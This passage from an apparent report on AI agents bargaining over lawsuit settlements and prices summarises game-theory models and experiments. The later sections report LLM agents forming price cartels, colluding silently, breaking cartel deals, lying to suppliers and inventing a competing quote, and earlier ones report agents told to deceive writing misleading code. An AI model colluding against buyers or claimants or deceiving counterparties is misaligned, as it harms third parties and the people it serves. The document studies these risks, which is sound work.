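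Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how accurate such judgments are. They gave models 239 human-written programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly for 88% of the programs when the researchers hid the programs' names and comments. It still got 84% after they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was mostly following the logic of the code.

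An accuracy of 88% may be too low for a program that goes to trial whenever it doubts the other side. Suppose two agents would both settle if each recognized that the other would, but each independently misreads the other 12% of the time. Both read correctly in only 77% of cases, so the other 23% go to trial. That is almost as many as the quarter that crashed when the agents could not read each other. But a settlement program could be much simpler than the programs in this test, and newer models should read code better than o4-mini.

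Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play two repeated dilemmas. Over ten rounds of rewriting, each agent could study its opponent's previous program, and its own program could read the opponent's current one during play. Some agents were told to cooperate, some to deceive and some simply to score as highly as possible. GPT-4o judged the programs and found that only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code meant mainly to mislead. Those agents did not do substantially better than their opponents.

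The programs read each other's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the agents came to rely on the results of earlier rounds. A person with a single injury claim has no earlier rounds to rely on. These games also have an obvious way to cooperate, so they do not test whether two models can agree on a price by exchanging code.

### Making failure cheaper without changing the bargaining

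If the agents cannot reliably avoid a crash, their principals can try to make it less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for instructions that leave every principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played. Such a change is a Pareto improvement because it leaves nobody worse off, and it is safe because nobody needs to estimate how often the agents crash.

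In their example, two countries dispute a desert that contains oil. Each country tells its representative to send only a political leader, never an army, but to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The representatives then face the same dilemma as before, but the worst outcome is a diplomatic standoff instead of a war.

In a lawsuit, the two sides could agree that if their agents fail to settle, a retired judge will decide the case from the documents. Suppose the odds and the award are the same as at trial, but this procedure costs each side $5,000 instead of $20,000. Each principal also tells its agent to bargain as though failure still meant a $20,000 trial. The agents then reach the same settlements as before, but if they fail to settle, each side saves $15,000 compared with a trial.

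The improvement depends on the instruction to bargain as before. An agent that knew the true cost would see that the plaintiff can expect $95,000 from the judge and should not accept $90,000. For both sides, being hard would then pay more whatever the other did, and every case would go to the judge:

| Arrangement | Agents' behavior | Cases without a settlement | Average gain per side over trial |
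|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial | Hard half the time | 25% | $15,000 |
| Judge, and agents bargain over the true cost | Always hard | 100% | $15,000 |
| Judge, and agents bargain as if facing trial | Hard half the time | 25% | $18,750 |

Each side's instruction has to depend on the other giving the same one. If the insurer's agent alone were told to treat failure as being as bad as a trial, the plaintiff's agent could always take a hard line, and the case would settle at $110,000 every time.

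Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way. This assumption is plausible for a program that sees only payoffs, but less certain for language models, whose choices in the chicken and prisoner's dilemma stories changed when researchers added explicit numbers.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. The principal gives its agent an extra goal that the principal does not share, so that others can threaten that goal instead of something the principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

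Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested surrogate goals in 101 scenarios in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a directory listing. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The owner's agent should give in to both threats equally often. The company then has the same chance of success with either, but if the agent refuses and the company burns its money, the restaurant is not harmed. The owner could make the company prefer the harmless threat by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the threat of rumors.

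Explaining this to a model in a prompt worked poorly. Further training on examples came much closer to the intended behavior, and so did splitting the task into three separate conversations, in which the model detected the surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and then responded to the translation. The last conversation left out the fact that the original threat was harmless, so that fact could not make the model's response bolder. Of the methods tested, splitting the task also caused the fewest side effects, which included agents protecting money from fire when nobody had made a threat.

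The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all several generations old. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against this. The agents could only give in or refuse, and the researchers did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch threats.

Newer models may not think of such arrangements unprompted. DiGiovanni's agenda reports that, anecdotally, current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even when given substantial background material. DiGiovanni's follow-up guide, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), explains how to test whether models endorse behavior that would rule out these arrangements.

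### Before and after the commitments are known

Program equilibrium describes programs that are already compatible, but DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) does not assume that they will be. Its model covers legal settlements, among other disputes, and divides bargaining at a time *T*, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. After *T*, the agents report their demands and what they will do if talks fail. If the demands are compatible, they split the surplus accordingly; otherwise, each follows its plan for failure.

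Before *T*, an agent can commit to part of a program, such as never accepting less than half, and leave the rest open. It can also think, find better ways to prove what its program is, and open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other side's commitments. If a plaintiff's agent cannot learn of the insurer's limit, the insurer has less reason to commit to one early. But if both agents close these channels, they may commit to incompatible figures.

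The model does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. Each program may be a sensible response to what its principal expected, but they may still crash because those expectations were wrong. This fits a one-off lawsuit well, since neither party has had a chance to learn what kind of program the other would submit.

DiGiovanni leaves out private information and partly believable commitments, but does not expect either to change which remedies look most promising. That seems right for the retired judge, because the cheaper procedure saves each side $15,000 whatever caused the talks to fail. It is less convincing for matching programs, because a plaintiff who privately knows that the case is worth $140,000 at trial has no reason to submit a program that settles at $100,000.

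### What the two sides would have to check

A party could show one program and run another, so someone has to verify that the program shown is the one that runs. The simplest solution is probably a neutral host that receives both programs and runs them, much as Cybersettle's computer received both sides' secret figures. The host could also hide each side's program from the other. Otherwise, an insurer might read the plaintiff's program, find the lowest acceptable figure and offer exactly that.

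Agreeing to a cheaper contest requires less new technology. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that legal contracts are already conditional commitments, because each party's promise depends on the other's. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) gives learning agents a similar mechanism that enforces a joint plan only if every agent accepts it. The parties to a lawsuit wouldn't have to read any code to sign an agreement to use the retired judge, but they would still need assurance that both agents bargain as if facing a trial.

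The parties may also disagree about what counts as an aggressive demand. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that both resolve to punish bullying but define a fair split differently, and end up at war. The same can happen when they share a definition. Suppose each side's program refuses anything worse than an even split of the surplus. The plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 55%, so the settlement range appears to run from $90,000 to $130,000 and an even split is $110,000. The insurer puts the chance at 45% and calculates an even split of $90,000. Both would prefer any price between $90,000 and $110,000 to a trial, but each program classifies the other's even split as an aggressive demand and goes to court.

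Agents can use safe Pareto improvements without agreeing on what is fair. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study these arrangements in games such as chicken in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, under the paper's conditions each agent will choose such an arrangement for itself, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. But each side must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, which is much harder than checking how it responds to the actual one.

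When a crash does less harm, both sides have more reason to bluff. A plaintiff who knows that a crash only sends the case to the retired judge may tell the agent to demand more, and the insurer may do the same. Participation independence, a condition in the agenda, requires each agent to make the same demand it would have made if the other side had refused the arrangement. The parties could meet this condition by each depositing a figure with a neutral host before learning whether the other had signed.

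Even then, a plaintiff who merely expects the insurer to sign can deposit a demand of $104,000, when they would have demanded $100,000 if they had known that failure meant a real trial. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, rules this out, but researchers disagree about whether it is necessary. It would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can tell from a deposited figure what the plaintiff would have demanded with different expectations.

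## What does machine speed itself change?

Software shortens the time between offers, cuts the cost of each round and leaves people less time to step in. An adjuster and a lawyer might exchange one figure a week, while two agents can exchange one a second at almost no cost and finish before either principal has read a message.

When both sides know everything, faster offers barely change the split. In Rubinstein's model, an insurer with a discount factor of 0.95 per round and an injured person with a factor of 0.8 settled at about $86,700. If every round took a thousandth of the time, both factors would be almost 1, but the injured person would still lose value more than four times as fast as the insurer, and the case would settle at about $87,500. The settlement would rise by about $800 because the insurer would lose its advantage from making the first offer.

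### Why a quick second offer undermines the first

Speed matters more when one side has private information. With equal numbers of weaker and stronger plaintiffs, the insurer's best single offer was $40,000, and half the cases went to trial. But that offer works only if it is final. Once the weaker plaintiffs have accepted, the insurer knows everyone left would cost it $160,000 in court, so it would raise its offer to $120,000. A weaker plaintiff who foresees this refuses the $40,000 and waits for the higher offer.

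A weaker plaintiff who settles for $120,000 would gain $80,000 compared with a trial. If waiting one round reduces the value of that gain to a fraction δ, the plaintiff refuses any first offer below $40,000 + δ × $80,000. With δ = 0.5, the insurer would have to offer $80,000. With δ = 0.99, it would have to offer $119,200, so it would gain almost nothing by separating the two groups.

The economist Ronald Coase described the same trap for monopolists in 1972. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, illustrate it with a supplier of mineral water who pumps at no cost and can change the price at will. Customers know that a low price is only moments away, so they wait for it. The supplier therefore has to open near its lowest price, and cannot start high and quickly work down, charging each customer the most they would pay. Gul and colleagues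 proved versions of this prediction, known as the *Coase conjecture*, as did Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985) in *Infinite-horizon models of bargaining with one-sided incomplete information*.

In a model from *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000), a seller who can change the price every week already loses most of its bargaining power, which leaves little for software to take away. The seller has no costs and faces a buyer whose valuation could be anything from zero to some maximum. If the seller could commit to one price, it would ask for half the maximum. At an interest rate of 10% a year, it opens at 4.2% of the maximum if it can change the price every week, and at 1.63% if it can change it every day.

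If the conjecture holds for the insurer, it immediately offers everyone $120,000 and no case goes to trial. The weaker plaintiffs get $80,000 more than under the single offer, while the stronger ones gain nothing, because $120,000 is what a trial would be worth to them. The insurer pays $120,000 on average, as much as if it took every case to court.

That result is fragile because in a lawsuit, unlike a sale of mineral water, the plaintiff's private information also affects what the insurer would lose in court. Ausubel and colleagues report that in this situation the conjecture holds only if the insurer's average cost of a trial is at least the amount the strongest plaintiff would accept. With equal numbers of weaker and stronger plaintiffs, both figures are exactly $120,000. If 60% of plaintiffs have weaker cases, the average trial costs the insurer only $112,000, so it will not pay everyone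 $120,000.

In that case, very fast offers produce a burst of settlements and then a long wait. By the formula in Ausubel and colleagues, a third of the weaker plaintiffs settle immediately for $60,000, and everyone else settles for $120,000 once delay has destroyed three-quarters of the surplus. If the surplus shrinks by 10% a month, that takes about 13 months. The average loss is $24,000 per claim, compared with $16,000 if the insurer makes a single final offer and 40% of cases go to trial. *Bargaining with Interdependent Values* (Deneckere and Liang, 2006) proved that repeated offers can do worse than a single one.

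An insurer that can commit to its first offer avoids the trap and goes back to offering $40,000. A slight chance that the insurer is committed may not be enough to produce this result. Kim found that when a committed seller chooses its price rationally, committed and uncommitted sellers both charge the low price unless commitment is likely enough.

When rounds take almost no time, a refusal also proves less about the party making it. Ausubel and colleagues describe a model by Admati and Perry in which a party that rejects an offer can cut off communication for as long as it chooses. A buyer with a low valuation proves it by staying away longer than would be worthwhile for an eager buyer. A plaintiff could show that its case is strong in the same way, but only by waiting in real time. A thousand refusals in a minute wouldn't show this, because a plaintiff with a weak case could make them too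 without losing anything.

### Programs that never give way

The Coase argument assumes that the insurer will raise its offer once it has learned enough. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) ask what happens if each side might face an opponent that always demands the same share, accepts that much or more, and refuses anything less. They call these types irrational, but a program with a fixed limit behaves this way.

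When offers come quickly, a bargainer that shows any flexibility soon has to concede everything, because the other side can wait. Flexible bargainers therefore have a reason to imitate unyielding ones. Each side either sticks to its opening demand or accepts the other's, with no gradual compromise, and the talks become a war of attrition.

Suppose that the plaintiff demands $110,000, the insurer offers $90,000, and the surplus shrinks by 10% a month. A side that gives in now gains $10,000. Waiting another month costs it about $1,000, but if the other side gives in, it gains an extra $20,000. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least 5% a month. In equilibrium each side gives in at exactly this rate. More generally, if both demand a share α of the surplus and delay costs a fraction *r* per month, the rate is

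*λ* = *r*(1 − *α*)/(2*α* − 1)

The formula includes the cost of delay but not the time between offers. Lowering the cost of delay doesn't save the parties anything. If software halves the monthly cost, each side gives in at half the rate and the talks last twice as long. A flexible side still gains only $10,000 on average, the same as if it had given in on the first day.

This is the outcome when the two sides are equally placed. If delay instead costs the insurer only 5% a month, and 4% of agents on each side are unyielding, the plaintiff is in the weaker position and gives in at the start 80% of the time. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as unyielding types become rare, but in this example that means more plaintiffs quickly accept $90,000.

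### A thousand rounds before the trial

None of these models has a trial date, though deadlines greatly affect when people settle. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) found that people in bargaining experiments reached many of their agreements in the final seconds before the deadline. *The Dynamics of Pretrial Negotiation* (Spier, 1992) models parties who go to court if they have not settled by the trial date. In the model, many cases settle just before trial and many others never settle, even as the time between offers approaches zero.

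In the running example, suppose a thousand offers fit into the last afternoon before trial, and nobody loses anything by waiting until evening. The insurer can make 999 worthless offers and then offer $40,000. The weaker plaintiffs accept because no better offer can follow, and the stronger ones go to trial. Half the cases end up in court, as they did when the insurer could make only one offer.

The insurer's power to do this depends on how much it loses by waiting for the deadline. A final offer of $40,000 saves it an average of $20,000 per claim compared with paying everyone $120,000. If the trial is two years away and the only cost of waiting is 10% annual interest, that saving is worth about $16,500 today. If the surplus instead shrinks by 10% a month, the saving is worth about $1,600, and the insurer has little reason to hold out. Claimants therefore benefit from quick offers mainly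 when the trial is distant and delay is expensive for the insurer.

Being faster than the other side can matter at the end of bargaining. If the plaintiff's agent makes the last demand, as in Reinganum and Wilde's model, weaker plaintiffs get $80,000 instead of $40,000 and fewer cases go to trial. An agent that can reply a few milliseconds before the cutoff could make the final proposal for its principal.

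Lower costs per round may also discourage early settlement. In Spier's model, a fixed cost for each bargaining period produces a U-shaped pattern, with many settlements at the start and end and few in between. Without that cost, settlements cluster only before the trial. Agents that bargain for free could therefore spend months exchanging offers that neither expects the other to accept.

Private deadlines are harder on the party with the earlier one. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) studies automated agents that can make offers at any moment but do not know each other's deadlines. In the only equilibrium, both wait until the first deadline arrives, and the agent with that deadline then concedes everything. They wait because an earlier offer would suggest that its sender was running out of time. A plaintiff who needs money by Friday would get $80,000 on Friday, even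 if the agents were fast enough to agree on Monday.

An agent that does not know the time may bargain better. Wittbrodt (2025), in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, shows that a bargainer who has lost track of the date may rationally refuse a final offer, which pushes the other side to make fair offers near the deadline. A language-model agent might also lose track of the date if its software does not give it a clock. But a principal who relied on this would risk missing the last chance to settle.

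Parties sometimes wait for news rather than for a better offer. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) models two sides who are both optimistic about the judge and know that public information about the case may arrive before trial. They settle as soon as it arrives. Before then, they may settle at once, on some later date, at the deadline or not at all, depending on how optimistic they are. Software that replies faster does not shorten the wait for news, because it cannot make a judge rule sooner or an injury heal faster.

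### When each program reacts to the other

Fast programs can also fail without any strategy. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics textbook, for over $1 million. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), one seller's program set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its own at about 127% of the first's, so each full cycle raised the prices by nearly 27%. The top price reached $23,698,655.93.

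The two Amazon sellers' pricing programs updated only once a day, according to Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* (2011). At that pace, a price takes about 52 days to climb from $100 to $23.7 million. With one update a second, it would take less than a minute. According to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, a person at one of the sellers eventually noticed and reset the price to $106.23, and the other program followed with $134.97.

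The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, was more serious because the trades went through. In their joint report that September, the two main US market regulators describe a program that began selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Prices recovered after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds.

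Settlement agents could form a similar loop if each based its figure on the other's. Suppose the insurer's agent offers 60% of the last demand, and the plaintiff's agent demands 180% of the last offer. The offer then grows by 8% a round, so an opening offer of $50,000 would pass $120,000 in the twelfth round. If the insurer's agent stops at its reservation value of $120,000, the loop can't leave the insurer worse off than a trial would, but it can still cost the insurer the whole $40,000 surplus.

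A reservation value gives less protection when a feedback loop can change it. Suppose an insurer offers 95% of what similar claims recently settled for, and claimants' software uses the same settlements to decide what to accept. After five updates, the kind of claim that once settled for $100,000 would settle for about $77,400. A plaintiff who knew that a trial was worth $80,000 would refuse that offer, but one who relied on the software might not. Allstate refitted Colossus every 12 to 18 months, so five updates would have taken at least five years, while a system that updated daily would need less than a week.

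The flash crash also depended on traders reselling the same contracts, which cannot happen in an ordinary injury claim. A closer parallel to the crash would be many agents making the same choice at once, as copies of one model did in Anthropic's experiments. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims, each with a 25% chance of going to trial. If the outcomes are independent, it can expect about 250 trials, give or take a few dozen. If every plaintiff uses the same agent and they all make the same choice, there could be 1,000 trials or none. The average is still 250, but the insurer might suddenly need $20 million for trial costs instead of about $5 million, and the courts would need far more judges.

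Anthropic also tested identical agents that shared a limited resource. Agents managing jobs on a system with little capacity flooded it by checking for openings 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. An insurer's human reviewers could face a similar flood if nothing discourages a claimant's agent from sending another demand. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and come from different companies.

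### Slowing the machines down

One way to reduce the advantage of speed is to collect offers and process them together at fixed times. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes this for stock exchanges, which mostly process orders one at a time. Traders spend heavily to be a fraction of a second faster than their rivals. If the exchange instead held an auction every tenth of a second, being a millisecond faster would rarely help, and traders would have to compete on price.

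Two parties to a lawsuit do not have rivals racing to take the same deal, so batching helps them less. It could still stop their agents from racing to make the last offer if both had to submit a final figure at the same time, as in blind bidding. But this can turn the talks into a game of chicken.

The interval between batches matters less than the number of rounds. With weekly offers and 10% annual interest, a weaker plaintiff who expected $120,000 next week would still refuse anything below about $119,850 today. But a rule that allowed only one offer would let the insurer commit to not raising it, and half the cases would again go to trial. Regulators who wanted calmer bargaining could therefore hurt weaker claimants by capping the number of offers instead of spacing them out.

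A cooling-off period gives a person time to cancel a settlement after the agents agree to it. That would help a claimant whose agent accepted $85,000 by mistake. But claimants would mostly cancel when they learned that their case was worth more, and insurers would lower their offers to cover that risk. The period also delays payment to people who need the money. If it runs past the trial date, the parties may have to prepare for a trial they expect to avoid, which uses up part of what settling would save them.

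Pauses during the talks have a similar problem with deadlines. The five-second pause in the flash crash gave buyers time to return, but a one-day pause on the eve of a trial could block the settlements that usually happen then. A pause rule would need to exempt the final days or also postpone the trial. A pause also does little unless someone uses it to review the case or new information arrives.

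A more selective rule requires human approval only above a threshold. If an insurer sets the threshold at $100,000, a person can catch an agent about to pay $1 million because of a misplaced zero. But the rule would miss 500 claims that each settled for $95,000 instead of $75,000, a total overpayment of $10 million. An automatic stop when total payments rise unusually fast would catch this sooner. Claimants need a check that sends unusually low settlements to a person.

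If each review takes ten minutes, one person can handle 48 in an eight-hour day, so an insurer with 1,000 such settlements a day would need 21 reviewers. Fewer reviewers would either approve cases without reading them or fall behind. The insurer might even benefit from a backlog, because an agent that can't reach a reviewer before the trial can believably say that $100,000 is its final offer.

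## Can negotiating agents collude, and against whom?

Agents that settle quickly can still harm people who have no say in the deal. Economists have studied this mostly among sellers, who can keep prices high through *tacit collusion*, without any agreement or message.

### How a high price lasts without an agreement

Suppose two sellers offer the same product and each earn $50 a day at a high price. A seller who charges a cent less wins every customer and earns almost $100. But if both follow a rule called a grim trigger, they keep the price high until one of them cuts it, and then both sell at cost forever. The seller who cuts earns that amount for one day and nothing afterwards.

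A seller who keeps the price high earns $50 every day. With a discount factor of δ per day, those earnings are worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ)

Cutting the price gains nothing if 50/(1 − δ) is at least 100, which means that δ must be at least 1/2. With *n* equal sellers, each earns 100/*n* a day, and the same steps give

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Five sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.8 and ten need at least 0.9, because with more sellers each has a smaller share to lose but can still take the same $100.

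Programs that change prices daily pass this test easily. At 10% annual interest, δ for a single day is about 0.9997, which would be high enough for more than 3,000 sellers to hold a price together. Nobody expects that many sellers to do so, so patience can't be the only obstacle. Sellers also have to notice a price cut and arrive at the same high price when many would do. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory shows which prices can last but does not predict which price a given set of programs will reach.

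### Learning to collude by trial and error

The simple learning algorithm in the claims example judged an offer only by its immediate result. Q-learning also counts what the choice leads to. The program keeps a separate estimate for every price in every situation, such as "both of us charged the high price yesterday", and updates it after each round:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the new situation − old estimate)

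Suppose δ is 0.95, *a* is 0.1, and the program values both keeping the high price and undercutting at $1,000. Keeping the price earns $50 and leads back to a situation worth $1,000, so its estimate stays at $50 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $1,000. Undercutting earns $100, but the rival responds with low prices, and the program's best option is then worth an estimated $600. That totals $100 + 0.95 × $600 = $670, so the estimate for undercutting moves a tenth of the way from $1,000 to $670, falling to $967. After enough rounds like this, the program stops undercutting.

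In 2020, Calvano and co-authors showed that Q-learning programs can reach this point without being told to collude. In their simulated market, the programs learned to charge above competitive prices and to punish a price cut with several rounds of low prices that gradually rose again. The result worried competition authorities, but critics doubted that it mattered outside a simulation. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, summarize the objections that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. Bichler and colleagues add that the result depends on the programs' settings and on the kind of market.

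Learning time is a serious obstacle to collusion. Bichler and colleagues paired seven other standard learning methods in a market for identical products. Methods that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to stabilize. Even 100,000 rounds take 274 years at one price a day. They take only 28 hours at one price a second, but few shops have enough customers to learn anything from a second of sales. Most of the programs also did not end up colluding, as 25 of the 28 pairings had reached the competitive price after 10 million rounds.

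One reply comes from real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Assad and co-authors, who found that pricing algorithms at German gas stations raised margins only where all the local competitors used them. The other reply is that language models are already trained when deployed.

### What language models do with prices

Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent was given both firms' past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself, but it could not message its rival and was not told that the rival was a program. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agents to maximize long-run profit, and one added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with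 both prompts. Without the reminder about lower prices, the two firms' profits came close to what a monopolist owning both would earn.

The researchers repeated the GPT-4 test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price for a product that cost $1 to supply was $1.79, compared with $1.47 under competition and $1.92 under a monopoly.

To find out why the agents avoided price cuts, Fish and colleagues reset finished GPT-4 runs to an earlier round and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. So concern about price wars helps keep prices up, but the effect is small and leaves much unexplained.

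Keppo and colleagues tested what breaks this kind of coordination, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They varied how far ahead each agent's instructions told it to look, what it could see and how many rivals it had:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
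| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Apart from the jump at three sellers, this is roughly what the theory predicts. But instructions about patience do not always work. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is better than later profit, prices hardly changed, and its notes mentioned price wars more often.

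Mixing different models is not a dependable safeguard either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested the cheapest models from four companies as sellers setting prices in four-seller markets without communication. Sellers in all-Claude and all-Gemini markets captured 72 to 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn, compared with 24% in all-DeepSeek markets and none in all-GPT markets. The GPT sellers still charged high prices, which drifted above even the monopoly level and drove buyers away. Adding Gemini to a market tended to make it more collusive, while adding Claude tended to make it less so. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

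The information an agent sees may matter more than which company built it. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they set a price every round after reading the full history, including rivals' prices. Agents that received summaries of their own results and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds moved toward competition. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's price or replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices the most. Individual runs varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

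### When the sellers can talk

Agents collude sooner and more explicitly when they can message each other. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, told each to maximize its own profit and gave them a private channel for messages. They began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin," and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

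In runs without a direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. But matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with the same product and costs would also charge identical prices if they competed as hard as they could. The price would have to stay well above the wholesale cost to show that they were limiting competition.

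Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has seen cartels form in a longer simulation, Vending-Bench Arena, where models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of water to $3, according to Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. In a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Сизов's *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch story, gives the details. The models were paying $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. Sol then charged $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched that price, Sol complained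 to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus.

None of the three newer models tested in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times, whereas the older Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. All three newer models still lied to suppliers, and Opus 5.5 invented a competing quote to get a discount. So developers can apparently train a model not to fix prices openly without making it honest in general. A model that refuses to join a cartel may also still coordinate silently, in the way that Fish and colleagues found.

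### Claimants cannot shop around

The buyers in these experiments can choose the cheapest seller, and that choice is what tempts a seller to break ranks. A person whom an insured driver has injured can't do this. The claim is against that driver, so only the driver's insurer will make an offer, and a rival that pays more generously does not gain any claimants. (A driver claiming on their own policy can at least change insurers afterwards.)

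Each insurer is already the only buyer of every claim against its customers, and the threat of a trial keeps its offers up. Insurers therefore have less to gain from colluding, but also less reason to stop if they do. This makes the pricing results weak evidence of how far settlements would fall. They are better evidence that agents can coordinate without being told to, and that seeing what the others are doing helps them.

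### Insurers that use the same valuation software

Insurers could still gain by coordinating if one insurer's settlements influence what claimants ask of the others. In the earlier example of commitment, paying $110,000 saved an insurer $10,000 on one trial but cost it $20,000 on a later claim, so an insurer that handled every claim in the market would refuse to pay. If four insurers of equal size share the market, the later claim will probably be against one of the other three. The insurer expects to bear only $5,000 of the later cost, so it pays the $110,000.

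If all four reason this way, each saves $10,000 but bears $20,000 of later costs. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, and all would be better off with a common ceiling of $90,000. Claimants would lose, because those who gave in would get $90,000 instead of $110,000 and those who refused would have to go to trial.

Insurers would find it hard to maintain such a ceiling just by watching each other. Each would gain $5,000 every time it quietly exceeded the ceiling, and rivals usually can't see what it paid because many settlements are confidential. Keppo and colleagues and Bichler and colleagues saw prices fall under similar conditions. A shared software vendor could help maintain the ceiling by collecting every insurer's results, basing its recommended figures on all of them and showing each insurer when its own adjusters paid more than the program advised.

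The evidence that this has happened is thin. Many American insurers use Colossus, but they may not get the same figures from it, since Allstate adjusted its copy region by region. The regulators who examined Allstate were not testing whether several insurers' offers moved together. Similar offers would be weak evidence of collusion anyway, because two accurate programs should give the same injury a similar value. Insurers could make the same complaint if thousands of claimants' law firms based their demands on EvenUp's pooled settlements.

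### RealPage and the law on shared pricing software

The main legal test of shared pricing software concerns RealPage, whose software helps landlords set apartment rents. Renters brought class actions in late 2022 and early 2023. They accused RealPage of helping landlords collude through its software, and also sued some 50 big companies that own or run apartments. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in the combined case in October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

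The settlement fund is $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling defendants also agreed to change their business practices, but they deny wrongdoing, and the settlements do not decide who was right. A settlement this large will make other software vendors careful, but it does not set a precedent that a court would have to follow in a case about insurance claims.

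Government cases have continued alongside the renters' suit. RealPage has settled with the federal government, but a group of states told a North Carolina court in September 2026 that the settlement does not resolve their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Landlords have been settling separately. Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reports a deal in the North Carolina case, and its *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports two more in the District of Columbia.

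American law on price-fixing generally requires an agreement, so rivals that merely watch each other and keep their prices high do not break it. Ghaemi argues in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* that tests of intent and agreement fit autonomous agents badly, since the agents can reach a collusive price that no person chose. A plaintiff has more evidence when competitors share software, because each has signed a contract with the same vendor and may be giving it private data. Keppo and colleagues say that the Justice Department's RealPage case targeted this sharing of information, and that their results support the theory behind the case. Their experiment showed less collusion when one of two agents had less data, but it did not test a vendor that pools every competitor's data.

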